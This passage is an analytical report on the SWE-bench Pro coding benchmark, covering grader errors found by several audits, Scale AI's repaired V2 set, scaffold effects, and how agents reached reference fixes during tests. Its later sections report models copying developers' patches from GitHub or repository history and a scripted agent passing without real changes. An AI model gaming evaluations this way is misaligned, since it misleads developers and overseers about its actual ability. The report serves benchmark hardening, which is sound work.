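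Deng and Da write that the requirements never include specific code and don't leak solutions. The Open Library description contains no code, but it reveals much of the developers' design. The team acknowledges that in this setting the benchmark tests whether agents can implement a change from detailed instructions, not whether they can resolve ambiguity. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could work from the short, vague reports that users normally write.

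### Scores without the requirements and interfaces

Deng and Da measured how much the added detail matters by giving two models only the problem statement. Both models ran on the public set with the early limits of 50 turns and $2 per task.

| Model | Full description | Problem statement only | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 8.4% | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% | 14.5 |

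Each model's score fell by about two thirds. GPT-5, which had solved 189 tasks, solved about 128 fewer. This result is hard to reconcile with Deng and Da's statement elsewhere in the paper that agents should be able to solve the tasks from the problem statement alone.

They attribute the drop to false negatives. Without the extra detail, agents write more varied solutions, and the tests accept only a narrow range of them. The Open Library task shows how this could happen, since an agent given only the problem statement would have to guess the function names.

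But the added detail also makes the work easier. It tells the agent which files to edit, which saves searching when the agent has only 50 turns. It also lists behaviour that an agent might otherwise overlook, such as the rule about the two request settings. Some of the lost solutions were probably incomplete, rather than correct solutions that the tests rejected. To separate these cases, someone would have to judge the failed patches without relying on the tests.

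The writers of the descriptions therefore had to include enough detail for correct solutions to pass the tests, without giving the agent part of the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Scale AI's later revision of the public set, identifies 22 tasks whose main fault was giving away details of the tests or the solution. In one, from the encrypted email service Tutanota, the description included an instruction to change the error-handling block around a particular call in a particular function, although the agent only needed to know which error the program should report when decryption fails.

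People disagree about what counts as giving away the answer. When engineers reviewed the possible faults that the auditors had flagged, the claim they rejected most often, 26 times, was that a task gave away the answer. A function name, for example, can hint at the design and also be something every correct solution needs.

Rewriting task descriptions also introduces a risk that is mostly absent from SWE-bench's original issues. The writer can misstate what the tests require, giving the agent precise instructions that conflict with the tests.

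### Datacurve's audit of the grader

In May 2026, Datacurve measured how often SWE-bench Pro's grader was wrong and used the results to promote DeepSWE, a rival benchmark it was launching. It drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and had ten configurations of leading models attempt each task three times, for 900 attempts in total. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the task.

The judge disagreed with the grader on 32% of the attempts. In 8.5% of them, the grader had passed a patch that the judge considered wrong, and in 24% it had failed a patch that the judge considered correct. (Datacurve's summary page gives slightly different figures, 8% and 25%.)

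The grader wrongly rejected about 216 of the 900 attempts (24%) and wrongly accepted about 77 (8.5%). Both percentages must be shares of all attempts, because their sum is roughly the 32% overall rate of disagreement that Datacurve gives. VentureBeat reported that the grader rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, as if the first figure were a share of correct solutions and the second a share of wrong ones. The overall rate would then be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

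The difference affects how unreliable the grader seems. Suppose it passed half of the attempts, or 450. Excluding the 77 false positives, 373 of those passes would be correct. Adding the 216 correct patches that failed would give 589 correct patches, of which the grader rejected 37%. The agents' true success rate would be about 65%, not 50%. Whatever the actual pass rate was, Datacurve's figures imply that the scores in its sample were about 15 points too low.

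These numbers are rough. Attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the sample is closer to 30 independent observations than to 900. If all the attempts at a task had the same outcome, the 95% interval around the 24% figure would extend about 15 points in each direction. The judge was also a language model, which could mistake a plausible patch for a correct one. But the same method found only 1.1% false negatives on DeepSWE, so the judge doesn't seem to approve failed patches indiscriminately.

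Datacurve's commercial interest is another reason for caution. Its summary page describes the tasks in benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro as "single-file changes", although the average reference patch in SWE-bench Pro changes about four files. This error favours Datacurve's own benchmark, but it does not affect how the judge graded patches.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

Two months later, OpenAI published a larger audit of the whole public set. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways.

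In the agent-assisted review, investigator agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked inside each task's environment, where they could read the repository, run tests and examine failed attempts. This helped them tell whether nearby code specified a detail that the description left out. After several independent runs, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision on whether the task was broken. In this review, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, were judged broken.

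In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken, and were more likely than the agents to find several faults in the same task. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of tasks being broken.

The reviewers found four main kinds of defect: overly strict tests, underspecified tasks, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. The first three had also appeared in SWE-bench. Misleading descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

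OpenAI's example of a contradiction is another Open Library task, in which the agent has to convert a book's table of contents to Markdown, a plain-text format. The description specifies the spacing exactly and gives examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description fails. The added detail makes this task worse, because an agent with vaguer instructions might have looked for the right format elsewhere in the code.

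Dan and colleagues give an example of a low-coverage test from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task asks for a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse, but the tests check only how it handles errors. A solution would pass even if one function stored nothing and another always reported that it found nothing.

OpenAI's figures don't include any faulty tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag, because neither review covered them. The filter also looked at how models failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions but a poor way to find tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI's count of low-coverage tests is therefore probably its least complete.

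OpenAI, too, had a commercial interest in the result. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) notes that the audit appeared in the same week as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) reports that Codex running GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in a ranking by the analysis firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on the ranking's other tests.

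Aggarwal and Hu at Purdue University later got a similar figure by applying the two-model method they had used on Verified to SWE-bench Pro. Both models flagged 258 of the 731 public tasks (35%) as having tests that would reject some reasonable solutions, compared with 23% on Verified. The flagged faults in SWE-bench Pro were also more often severe, meaning that the tests checked how the developers had written the fix rather than whether the problem was gone. Of all public tasks, 16% had such severe faults, about twice the share in Verified.

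The 35% figure is less certain than the one for Verified. When Aggarwal and Hu tested the method on tasks known to be overly strict, it found 97% of those from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro. They also had no set of SWE-bench Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the method wrongly flags a fair task. The models did not see the repositories and may have flagged details that existing code would settle, which could explain why the 35% figure is higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI's two reviews found faults in 23% and 25% of the tasks, not counting low-coverage tests, which Aggarwal and Hu did not look for.

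SWE-bench Pro has more overly strict tests than Verified, even though its long descriptions were supposed to prevent them. One likely reason is that larger changes involve more names, values and messages, and the description writers have to mention every one that a test checks. OpenAI also removed 68% of the tasks it screened for Verified, while Deng and Da tried to make flawed tasks fair by adding information.

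Datacurve's false-negative rate is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's results. If 24% of all attempts were correct patches that the grader rejected, then at least 24% of the sampled tasks, about the share OpenAI found, must have had tests that could reject a correct patch. But if only that share of tasks were faulty, almost every attempt at them must have been a correct patch that the tests rejected. Datacurve's sample probably included more faulty tasks than average, which could easily happen by chance with 30 tasks, or its judge counted some incorrect patches as correct.

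OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro less than five months after making it. It blamed the source material of both benchmarks, which developers wrote for each other, often during long discussions, and which does not always form a self-contained test. OpenAI did not name a replacement, but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

### How scores exceeded the apparent ceiling

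OpenAI reports in the same audit that the best published score had reached 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks. The agent must have passed many of the broken tasks, because without them it could have scored at most 73% by the agent-assisted review's count or 66% by the engineers' count. OpenAI does not explain how the agent passed them.

This is partly because low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, while the other three defects usually make a correct solution fail. The agent-assisted review classed 4.1% of the public tasks as having low-coverage tests, while for 9.4% of them this was the label the engineers chose most often. The table shows how much such tasks can raise the ceiling.

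| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Broken tasks with low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Highest score if all of these pass too | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Other broken tasks that the agent must still have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Even if the agent had solved every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests, it would have scored four or five points below 80.3%. To reach that score, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers had faulted for other reasons, and more if it failed any sound tasks.

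An overly strict test rejects some correct solutions, but not all of them. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent can pass such a test by guessing the required detail, inferring it from the repository or recalling it from training. Guessing often works when the developers made the most obvious choice. Four tasks in their data have tests that demand details such as a particular order or error message, but nearly all the top agents on Verified make the same choice as the developers and pass.

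Their Verified results also give a rough idea of how often agents solve tasks with overly strict tests. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of these tasks and 88% of the others. If an agent solved 31% of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro and every sound one, it would score 76% to 81%, a range that includes the reported 80.3%. But if it solved 88% of the sound tasks, it would score 69% to 72%. So the agent that scored 80.3% either solved almost all the sound tasks or did much better on the broken ones than the earlier agents did on Verified.

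When a task's description is misleading, a pass is harder to explain as a guess. In the spacing task, an agent could pass by ignoring the instructions and following other code in the project, if that code uses two spaces. Otherwise, it would have to know what the developers had written.

Some agents could find the developers' solution online or in the project's history. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied the reference patch word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks and failed the other 114. Those 114 failures are more than enough to make up the difference between the apparent ceiling and 80.3%. They don't name the model, so this does not show that the 80.3% score depended on copying.

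The scaffold also affects scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored the 80.3% in a scaffold that Anthropic chose. On Deng and Da's leaderboard, which uses a standard set-up, the best public score in October 2026 was 61.5%, according to Morph's copy, which is below even the stricter ceiling of 66%. The same page lists a score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 among results that developers reported themselves, but doesn't specify which version of the benchmark was used. If it was the original, the model passed at least 126 (63%) of the tasks that the agent-assisted review had judged broken.

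The rise that OpenAI describes, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, therefore reflects several changes. The 23.3% reported by Deng and Da's team was GPT-5's score under the early limits on turns and cost, which had held the models back. Models clearly improved as well, but these two scores don't show by how much.

### Wrong solutions that pass

OpenAI counted relatively few low-coverage tests, but it reviewed tasks, not the patches that had passed. For Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, the passing patches were the starting point. Their program, TestJack, uses GPT-5.5 to look for requirements that a passing patch violates:

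1. An auditing agent builds three copies of the project: one with the patch under review, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. It divides the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests check.
3. It examines the patch for likely faults, such as code that the hidden tests never run, or expected test results written directly into the program.
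4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test. The test must fail on the patch under review and pass on the reference patch.
5. A second agent decides whether the description really asks for what the test checks. It may not use the reference patch to infer requirements. If at least one test survives this check, the patch counts as wrong.

This procedure is meant to avoid the main weakness of SWE-ABS, whose tests sometimes copied quirks of the reference patch. TestJack takes the requirements from the description and uses the reference patch only to check that the tests work. If the description only hints at a behaviour, TestJack can count this as a fault in the task rather than in the patch.

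Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt each public SWE-bench Pro task twice, at medium effort and with the mini-swe-agent scaffold. The model's patches passed in 751 of 1,462 attempts. TestJack found faults in 219 of these passing patches (29.2%), and counting these as failures would lower the score from 51.4% to 36.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, with the same model and scaffold, TestJack rejected 7.6% of the passing patches.

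SWE-bench Pro's detailed descriptions probably account for part of this difference. A patch for the Open Library task could add Google Books but not log the warning about multiple matches. If the hidden tests don't check for the warning, the patch passes the benchmark but fails the audit. Calling the patch incomplete is fair because the requirement list is explicit, but the 29.2% figure doesn't distinguish a missing warning from a feature that doesn't work.

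The result also depends on how the auditor looks for faults. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version of TestJack on DeepSWE that audits a few attempts at each task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It rejected 1,822 patches, about half of which the full audit had accepted. The full audit rejected 1,240. The team attributes the disagreements mainly to unclear task descriptions. It did not use the cheaper version on SWE-bench Pro because there were too few attempts per task.

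In DeepSWE, TestJack rejected 43.5% of the passing patches, or 20% of all attempts, while Datacurve's judge found false positives in just 0.3% of its sample. The two samples differed in models and tasks, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A judge that reads a patch can miss faults that appear only when someone runs a new test, and TestJack may count omissions that most reviewers would forgive. Datacurve's figure of 8.5% for SWE-bench Pro could also be too low if its judge missed such faults. TestJack's figure for SWE-bench Pro is 15%, also as a share of all attempts.

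TestJack examines only patches that passed, so it cannot restore credit to correct patches that failed. The corrected score of 36.4% is therefore not an estimate of the model's true success rate. Correcting for Datacurve's two error rates would raise the average score in its sample by about 15 points, while TestJack's correction lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 15. Nobody has yet published an audit of the original benchmark that checks passing and failing patches with equally thorough tests, so the size and direction of the net error remain uncertain for any particular model.

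### Scale AI's response

Scale AI started correcting the tests before Datacurve or OpenAI published an audit. In February 2026, Deng and Da's team announced that it had removed some outdated tests, including ones that required the year to be 2025, and others it had included by mistake.

Its main response to OpenAI's findings was the revised version of the public set. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it. They argue that benchmarks need ongoing maintenance, because an unfair test may go unnoticed until agents are good enough to write correct solutions that it rejects. This is a fair explanation of why the faults attracted little attention in 2025, when most agents failed long before a missing detail could matter. But it does not explain errors like the one in the spacing task, which anyone could have found by comparing the description with the tests.

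The two companies also disagree about the remedy. OpenAI wants developers to write new benchmarks, while Scale AI chose to correct the existing tasks. It repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, more than the 286 that OpenAI's filter had flagged. But for nearly half of the 480, it changed only the files that control grading.

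## The repair of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is Scale AI's corrected version of the public set. Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks, discarded 89, and changed the other 251 only by fixing grading code that all tasks share. The best agent they tested solved all but four of the remaining 642 tasks.

Scale AI released the new set of 642 tasks on 22 September 2026, and anyone who downloads SWE-bench Pro without choosing a version now gets that set, according to Morph's page on the benchmark. *ContextWeaver* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, calls the new set simply SWE-Bench Pro. A score published since September could therefore refer to either version, and scores on the two are not comparable.

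### Three rounds of audit and a final review

In the first round, the team fixed 40 tasks in which the reference patch included test files or the description didn't follow the standard layout. In the second, an automated audit checked how hard each task was, whether its description matched its tests, and whether an agent could cheat. It flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised these and reran the audit until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed.

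That audit missed many flawed tasks. The third round flagged 200 tasks, and the team discarded 89 of them. First, a language model compared every description with the tests and the reference patch, without running any code, and a human auditor reviewed its findings. This check flagged 161 tasks. The team then had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempt every task, each in its developer's own scaffold and in mini-swe-agent. A judge model read the failed runs to determine whether the model or the task was at fault. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first check had missed.

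Next, 23 contracted engineers ruled on every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. For each alleged fault, they had to cite the file and line that proved or disproved it. The most serious flags got a second independent review and then a third from the project team. The engineers found the flag was wrong on 45 tasks.

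Finally, the team reviewed the whole set again and edited another 340 tasks. Dan and colleagues attribute the other 51 of the 391 repairs to the engineers' rulings. Since these two steps account for every repair, it is unclear how many of the second round's edits survived. The third-round audits had flagged only 68 of the 391 repaired tasks.

### Correcting descriptions but not tests

When editing a description, the engineers had to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They could not loosen a test to fit a description, or rewrite a correct description to fit a wrong test. If the test was at fault, they discarded the task. In one discarded task, the description says that a function takes one type of object, but the test passes it another.

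Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Leaving the tests alone also avoids a problem the SWE-ABS team ran into, where newly written tests copied quirks of the reference patch. But it meant that engineers could do little about low-coverage tests except discard the tasks. They made one exception, adding a single check to a task from the access-control tool Teleport.

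Telling a wrong test from one that only needs a better description takes judgement. Most of the repaired descriptions gained a short statement of something the tests already required, such as an exact value, an error message or the order of a list. This makes an overly strict test fair without changing it. Engineers discarded a task if its test depended so closely on the developers' code that explaining the test would have given away the solution.

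A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then tried to solve each task from its revised description. The team kept the edit only if the solution passed the hidden tests.

Having an engineer attempt the task is a better check than having a model try it, because a model may have memorized details that the description still lacks. A rival repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified by Zheng and colleagues, relied on trial runs by models and revised 102 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty. However, one engineer's success shows only that the description is sufficient for one reasonable solution. Another correct solution might still fail, and the check doesn't test whether the grader rejects wrong ones.

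### Why two thirds of the tasks changed

Dan and colleagues count each task once, under the fault that its main edit addressed.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests check something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description gives away tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Low-coverage tests | 1 | 33 |
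| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the public set, although OpenAI had estimated that about 30% was broken. Most of the difference comes from 223 tasks in which the team changed only grading files. Many of these edits made the grader more reliable without resolving any dispute about what a correct solution is. For example, the old grader ran all of a Go project's tests when it needed only a few, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. In some JavaScript tasks, it assigned test results to the wrong file.

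The count also depends on where Scale AI stores its code, because a fix counts as a repair if it changes a file that belongs to one task, but not if it changes a file that all tasks share. Without the 223 tasks, 257 remain. In another 21 tasks, the team either reworded the description without fixing a fault or discarded the task although no flag against it had held up. Excluding these leaves 236 tasks, or 32%, which is between the 27% and 34% that OpenAI's two reviews found.

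Both projects also report a figure of 200 tasks, but they counted at different stages of review. OpenAI's 200 are the tasks its agent-assisted review finally judged broken. Scale AI's 200 are those flagged in the third round, before the engineers had ruled on them, and 43 of those remain in V2 without task-specific edits. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check how far the two lists overlap.

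### Two repaired tasks

One task from Flipt shows how a better grader can change the verdict on the same solution. The agent has to replace an old setting for tracing, which records how requests move through the program. Claude Opus 5 did this and updated a sample configuration file, as any correct patch would.

The hidden tests come with their own changes to that sample file. The old grader restored any test code the agent had edited but, by design, left sample data alone. It therefore could not apply the hidden changes on top of the agent's, and it failed the patch without running a test. The repaired grader first restores every file that the hidden tests change. With the same patch from Opus 5, the tests ran and passed. A patch from the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also went from fail to pass. On the original set, 44 runs had failed for this reason.

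In the other example, from the security scanner Vuls, a better description changed what the agents built. The task is to list the applications installed on a Mac. To pass one hidden test, the scanner must report an application stored as `Sample.app`, whose name it cannot read, as `Sample`. Under the original description, agents had to keep names exactly as the system returned them, apart from trimming spaces. Agents reported `Sample.app` or copied the system's error text into the name field, and every run failed.

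The revised description tells agents to fall back on the folder's name without the `.app` ending and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that attempted the revised task passed. Dan and colleagues examined 27 repaired descriptions this way. Every agent had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair, and the strongest systems now all solve 15.

The Vuls repair is clearly fair, since the old text pointed agents to the wrong answer. But the repairs add detail to descriptions that were already very specific, so V2 is an even weaker test than the original of how agents handle a vague request.

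### Scores on the full set and the Hard split

Dan and colleagues gave every system 50 minutes per task. Most of the Claude and GPT models ran in their developers' own scaffolds, while Gemini and the open-weight models used mini-swe-agent. Scores on the 642 tasks ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%. Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9%, and the open-weight model Inkling scored 89.9%.

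Gemini ran out of time on 78 tasks. The grader tested whatever patch existed at that point, and 65 of the tasks still passed. The other 13 make up more than a third of Gemini's 33 failures, so its score partly reflects its speed.

The team selected 51 tasks as a Hard split to separate the systems better. Scores on it range from 52.9% (27 tasks) to 98.0% (50 tasks). Gemini and OpenAI's Astra did equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini only 30. A gap of 16 tasks is too large to be explained by chance. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because each task is worth about two percentage points. The 95% interval for the lowest score runs from about 40% to 66%. The intervals for Astra's 46 and the top system's 50 overlap, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the split cannot rank the top four systems.

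The split may also be easier than its name suggests. A task qualified if at least two of five model families failed on it, which produced 54 candidates, and experts removed three. After this selection, the team edited the descriptions of 39 of the 51 remaining tasks in its final review. Some of the earlier failures may have come from missing details that the descriptions now supply, which could help explain why the best system solved all but one of the tasks. Selecting tasks that certain models had failed also puts those models at a disadvantage compared with models that weren't used in the selection.

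### Three models in three scaffolds

Dan and colleagues also tested how much the scaffold affects the score. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. The numbers in brackets are Hard tasks solved, out of 51.

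| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the scaffold made almost no difference to accuracy. The only gap too large to be explained by chance was 1.7 points, between Kimi K3's results with Pi and with OpenCode. Across all the runs, the task accounts for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Dan and colleagues conclude that for open-weight models the scaffold changes the cost but not the accuracy.

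Their own results for Inkling do not fit that conclusion. Its score differs by 7.5 points between scaffolds, and it solved 21 of the Hard tasks in Pi but 32 in OpenCode. Inkling is the weakest of the three models. The other two solve nearly every task, so no scaffold could raise their scores much. The tiny share of variation due to the scaffold therefore partly reflects how easy the set has become.

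A smaller test on harder tasks gives the conclusion some support. According to Morph's page about Deng and Da's benchmark, a team at the research institute imec ran two open-weight models on 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Pi in September 2026. The models solved only about half of the tasks, which left plenty of room for a scaffold to help. One model solved 33, 31 and 28 tasks, and the other solved 32, 33 and 32. With only 64 tasks, the test could easily miss a real difference of several points.

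Scaffolds did have a large effect on cost for some models in both tests. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, though GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. One of imec's models cost twice as much to run in Claude Code as in Codex.

Dan and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs. For all three models, the odds of solving a task were about twice as high when the agent ran tests after its last edit. A typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful one, so agents tended to fail after long attempts rather than by giving up early.

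### Whether the repaired tasks are sound

Dan and colleagues define a task as valid if every solution that meets the description passes and every other solution fails. They have good evidence that the tasks are solvable. The reference patch passes all 642 tasks, an empty patch fails all of them, and at least one of the strongest systems solved each task. They have much less evidence that the tests reject incomplete solutions.

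The judge model examined only failed runs, so it never checked wrong patches that passed. Finding low-coverage tests therefore depended mainly on people and models reading the tests. The team put 34 tasks (5%) in the low-coverage category, while OpenAI's engineers put 9.4% there.

The TestJack audit suggests that many weak tests remain in V2. Yao and colleagues found faults in 219 passing patches on the original public set, with two attempts per task, so the faulty patches must come from at least 110 tasks. Even if all 89 tasks that Scale AI discarded were among those 110, at least 21 are still in V2, and the team strengthened the tests of only one task. The real number is probably higher, because the team discarded many tasks for other reasons. Some of the solutions behind the 99.4% may therefore be incomplete. Dan and colleagues do not report a check like TestJack's on the patches that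 passed.

The audit may also have favoured some of the models that the team then ranked. The judge could flag a task for repair if a test rejected a correct solution by Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, but would have been more likely to miss a test that rejected only Gemini's or Inkling's correct solutions. Opus 5 came first, 29 tasks ahead of Gemini, and the judge had flagged 39 tasks that the other method had missed, so the bias could in principle account for part of that lead. The bias is probably small, however, because Kimi K3 played no part in that audit and still solved 97.5% of the tasks.

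None of the repairs prevents memorisation, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that remembers the developers' patch would benefit from the repaired grader as much as one that works out the solution. The public tasks appeared in September 2025, before Opus 5's knowledge cutoff of May 2026. Ganhotra points out that AI companies had already noticed memorisation on the original set. OpenAI added a note about "evidence of memorization" to the SWE-bench Pro score in its launch post for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's checks for Claude Opus 4.7 also flagged some of the tasks.

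Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should exist without an audit trail that records what reviewers found and removed, the hidden requirements in the tests and the checks for leaks. V2 comes much closer to this standard than OpenAI's audits did. Scale AI kept the original set available, so anyone can compare the old and new versions of a task, and it released the grade for every task in every run. Its list of released material does not include the engineers' rulings on individual flags, which outsiders would need to judge whether the discards were justified.

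### Uses for a nearly solved benchmark

Dan and colleagues give four reasons to keep using a set that the best systems have almost completed. First, it is useful to know that these systems fail fewer than 1% of the tasks when the grading is correct, because this means that small differences between them do not reflect ability. Second, most systems in use are weaker or cheaper, and their scores still range from 87.2% to 97.5% on the full set and from 52.9% to 88.2% on the Hard split. Third, developers can compare cost and speed more fairly when every task is solvable. Fourth, a company can use the set to check for new faults after changing its agent, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves deserves investigation.

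The last two reasons are the most convincing, because they do not depend on small differences in the score. A full run costs roughly $1,500 to $1,900 with the commercial models, which is affordable for a company that tests each major version of its agent.

The set is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested some of the same models on 100 harder tasks that engineers had written for the purpose. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0%, although Gemini solves about 95% of V2. Pigott selected the tasks for their difficulty and gave partial credit, so the scores are not comparable with those on V2. But the gap of almost 24 points shows that a nearly solved benchmark can miss a large difference between two models.

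### The held-out and commercial sets

Dan and colleagues repaired only the public set. There is no sign that Scale AI has repaired the 858 held-out tasks or the 276 commercial ones, which together make up 61% of the original benchmark. In October 2026, Deng and Da's leaderboard page still described both sets without mentioning any repair and ranked models on the original 731 public tasks.

All three sets went through the same preparation, so the other two probably have similar faults. Only Scale AI can check the commercial tasks, but if 30% of them were broken, that would be about 83 tasks.

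The unequal repair has also made comparisons between public and commercial scores misleading. The best commercial score is 51.5%, while leading systems now solve about 99% of the public tasks in V2. Much of that gap comes from newer models, different scaffolds and repaired tasks, so it is very weak evidence of how agents cope with private code.

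## Keeping the reference fix away from the agent during the test

The repairs in V2 make tasks fairer, but an agent can still pass a task without solving it by finding the developers' fix during the test. SWE-bench and most of its successors take their tasks from public projects whose developers have already fixed the problem. The reference patch therefore exists before the test starts, and whoever runs the test has to keep the agent from accessing it.

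Contamination happens in training, but an agent can also find the reference fix during the test. Testers can't remove a memorised patch from a model, but they do control the agent's environment. Measures against contamination don't help much here. A copyleft licence doesn't stop an agent from opening a project's web page. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench collect issues newer than the model, but only ones that developers have already fixed, so the fix is usually online by the time the agent starts.

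### How an agent can reach the fix

The first place an agent can find the fix is the project's own history. A full copy of a repository includes every past version of the code. To set up a task, benchmark developers return the files to their state before the fix, but that alone doesn't delete the later versions, so the fix can remain in the agent's copy. Users reported this problem in SWE-bench in 2025 and later in SWE-bench Pro. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their images, but that testers who downloaded the images earlier may still have it.

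Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the clean-up also missed some tasks. The code that built their SWE-bench Multilingual images removed later history only from Python projects, so the images for other languages still contained the reference fixes.

The second route is the internet access that agents often have for installing packages, which can also let them reach the original project on GitHub. Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, describes an agent that found a web page with both the hidden tests and the reference patch for its task. Another agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, but the test environment contained a newer copy of jq in which the bug no longer occurred. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

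A third problem arises when the grader runs in the environment the agent has just altered, as SWE-bench Pro's original grader did. It restored the test files but not the other software the tests depend on. Dan and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with a scripted agent that passed without changing any of the project's source code.

### How often agents look up the answer

In a conference talk about Datacurve's benchmark, Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, reported how often models tried to recover the fix from a project's history.

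| Model or family | Reported rate of history look-ups |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% |
| Gemini models | About 1% on average |
| GPT models | None observed |

Shi describes these as attempts, which may not have succeeded, and gives no denominators. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* instead reports the same two Claude figures, 25% and 18%, as the share of each model's passes on SWE-bench Pro that came from copying the fix. It also reports that both models copied the fix in more than 12% of the runs Datacurve reviewed.

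VentureBeat's version is more likely to be right. Datacurve reviewed about 90 runs per model, so 12% is about 11 runs for each. If those runs were 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's, the models passed about 49% and 68% of their runs, which are plausible SWE-bench Pro scores for them. Either way, the sample is small, and Datacurve used a language model rather than a person to identify the runs that had copied the fix.

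Jain's team found much higher rates in a newer model. They had an auditing agent read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the task and everything Claude did, but not whether Claude passed. It found that Claude had taken the fix from the public web in 57% of the runs and from the repository's history in 9%. Among the successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, 63% had retrieved the fix. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

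How often models look up published fixes varies a great deal between set-ups. Before V2 closed the network, one leading model had copied published fixes for almost half of the public set. In a later run with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites on only 32 of 642 tasks (5%), and downloaded the task's own repository on 25 of them. The two runs used different models and may have used different prompts. Jain reports that look-ups became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

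### How much the look-ups raise scores

An agent may copy a fix that it could have written itself, so the share of copied solutions overstates how much copying raises the score. To measure the effect, testers have to block the routes to the fix and run the agent again.

With GitHub blocked, the model that had copied 351 fixes still solved 237 of those tasks. The 114 it failed account for 15.6 points on the full set. Part of that loss may be due to chance, because an agent that reruns only tasks it has solved will fail some of them through run-to-run variation.

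Dan and colleagues report that blocking leaks in SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the rival repair, turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of changes each way, which suggests that it explains only about 15 of the 186.

Other teams compared whole scores before and after closing one or both routes.

| Model | Benchmark | Routes closed | Drop in points |
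|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | History and network | 20.7 |
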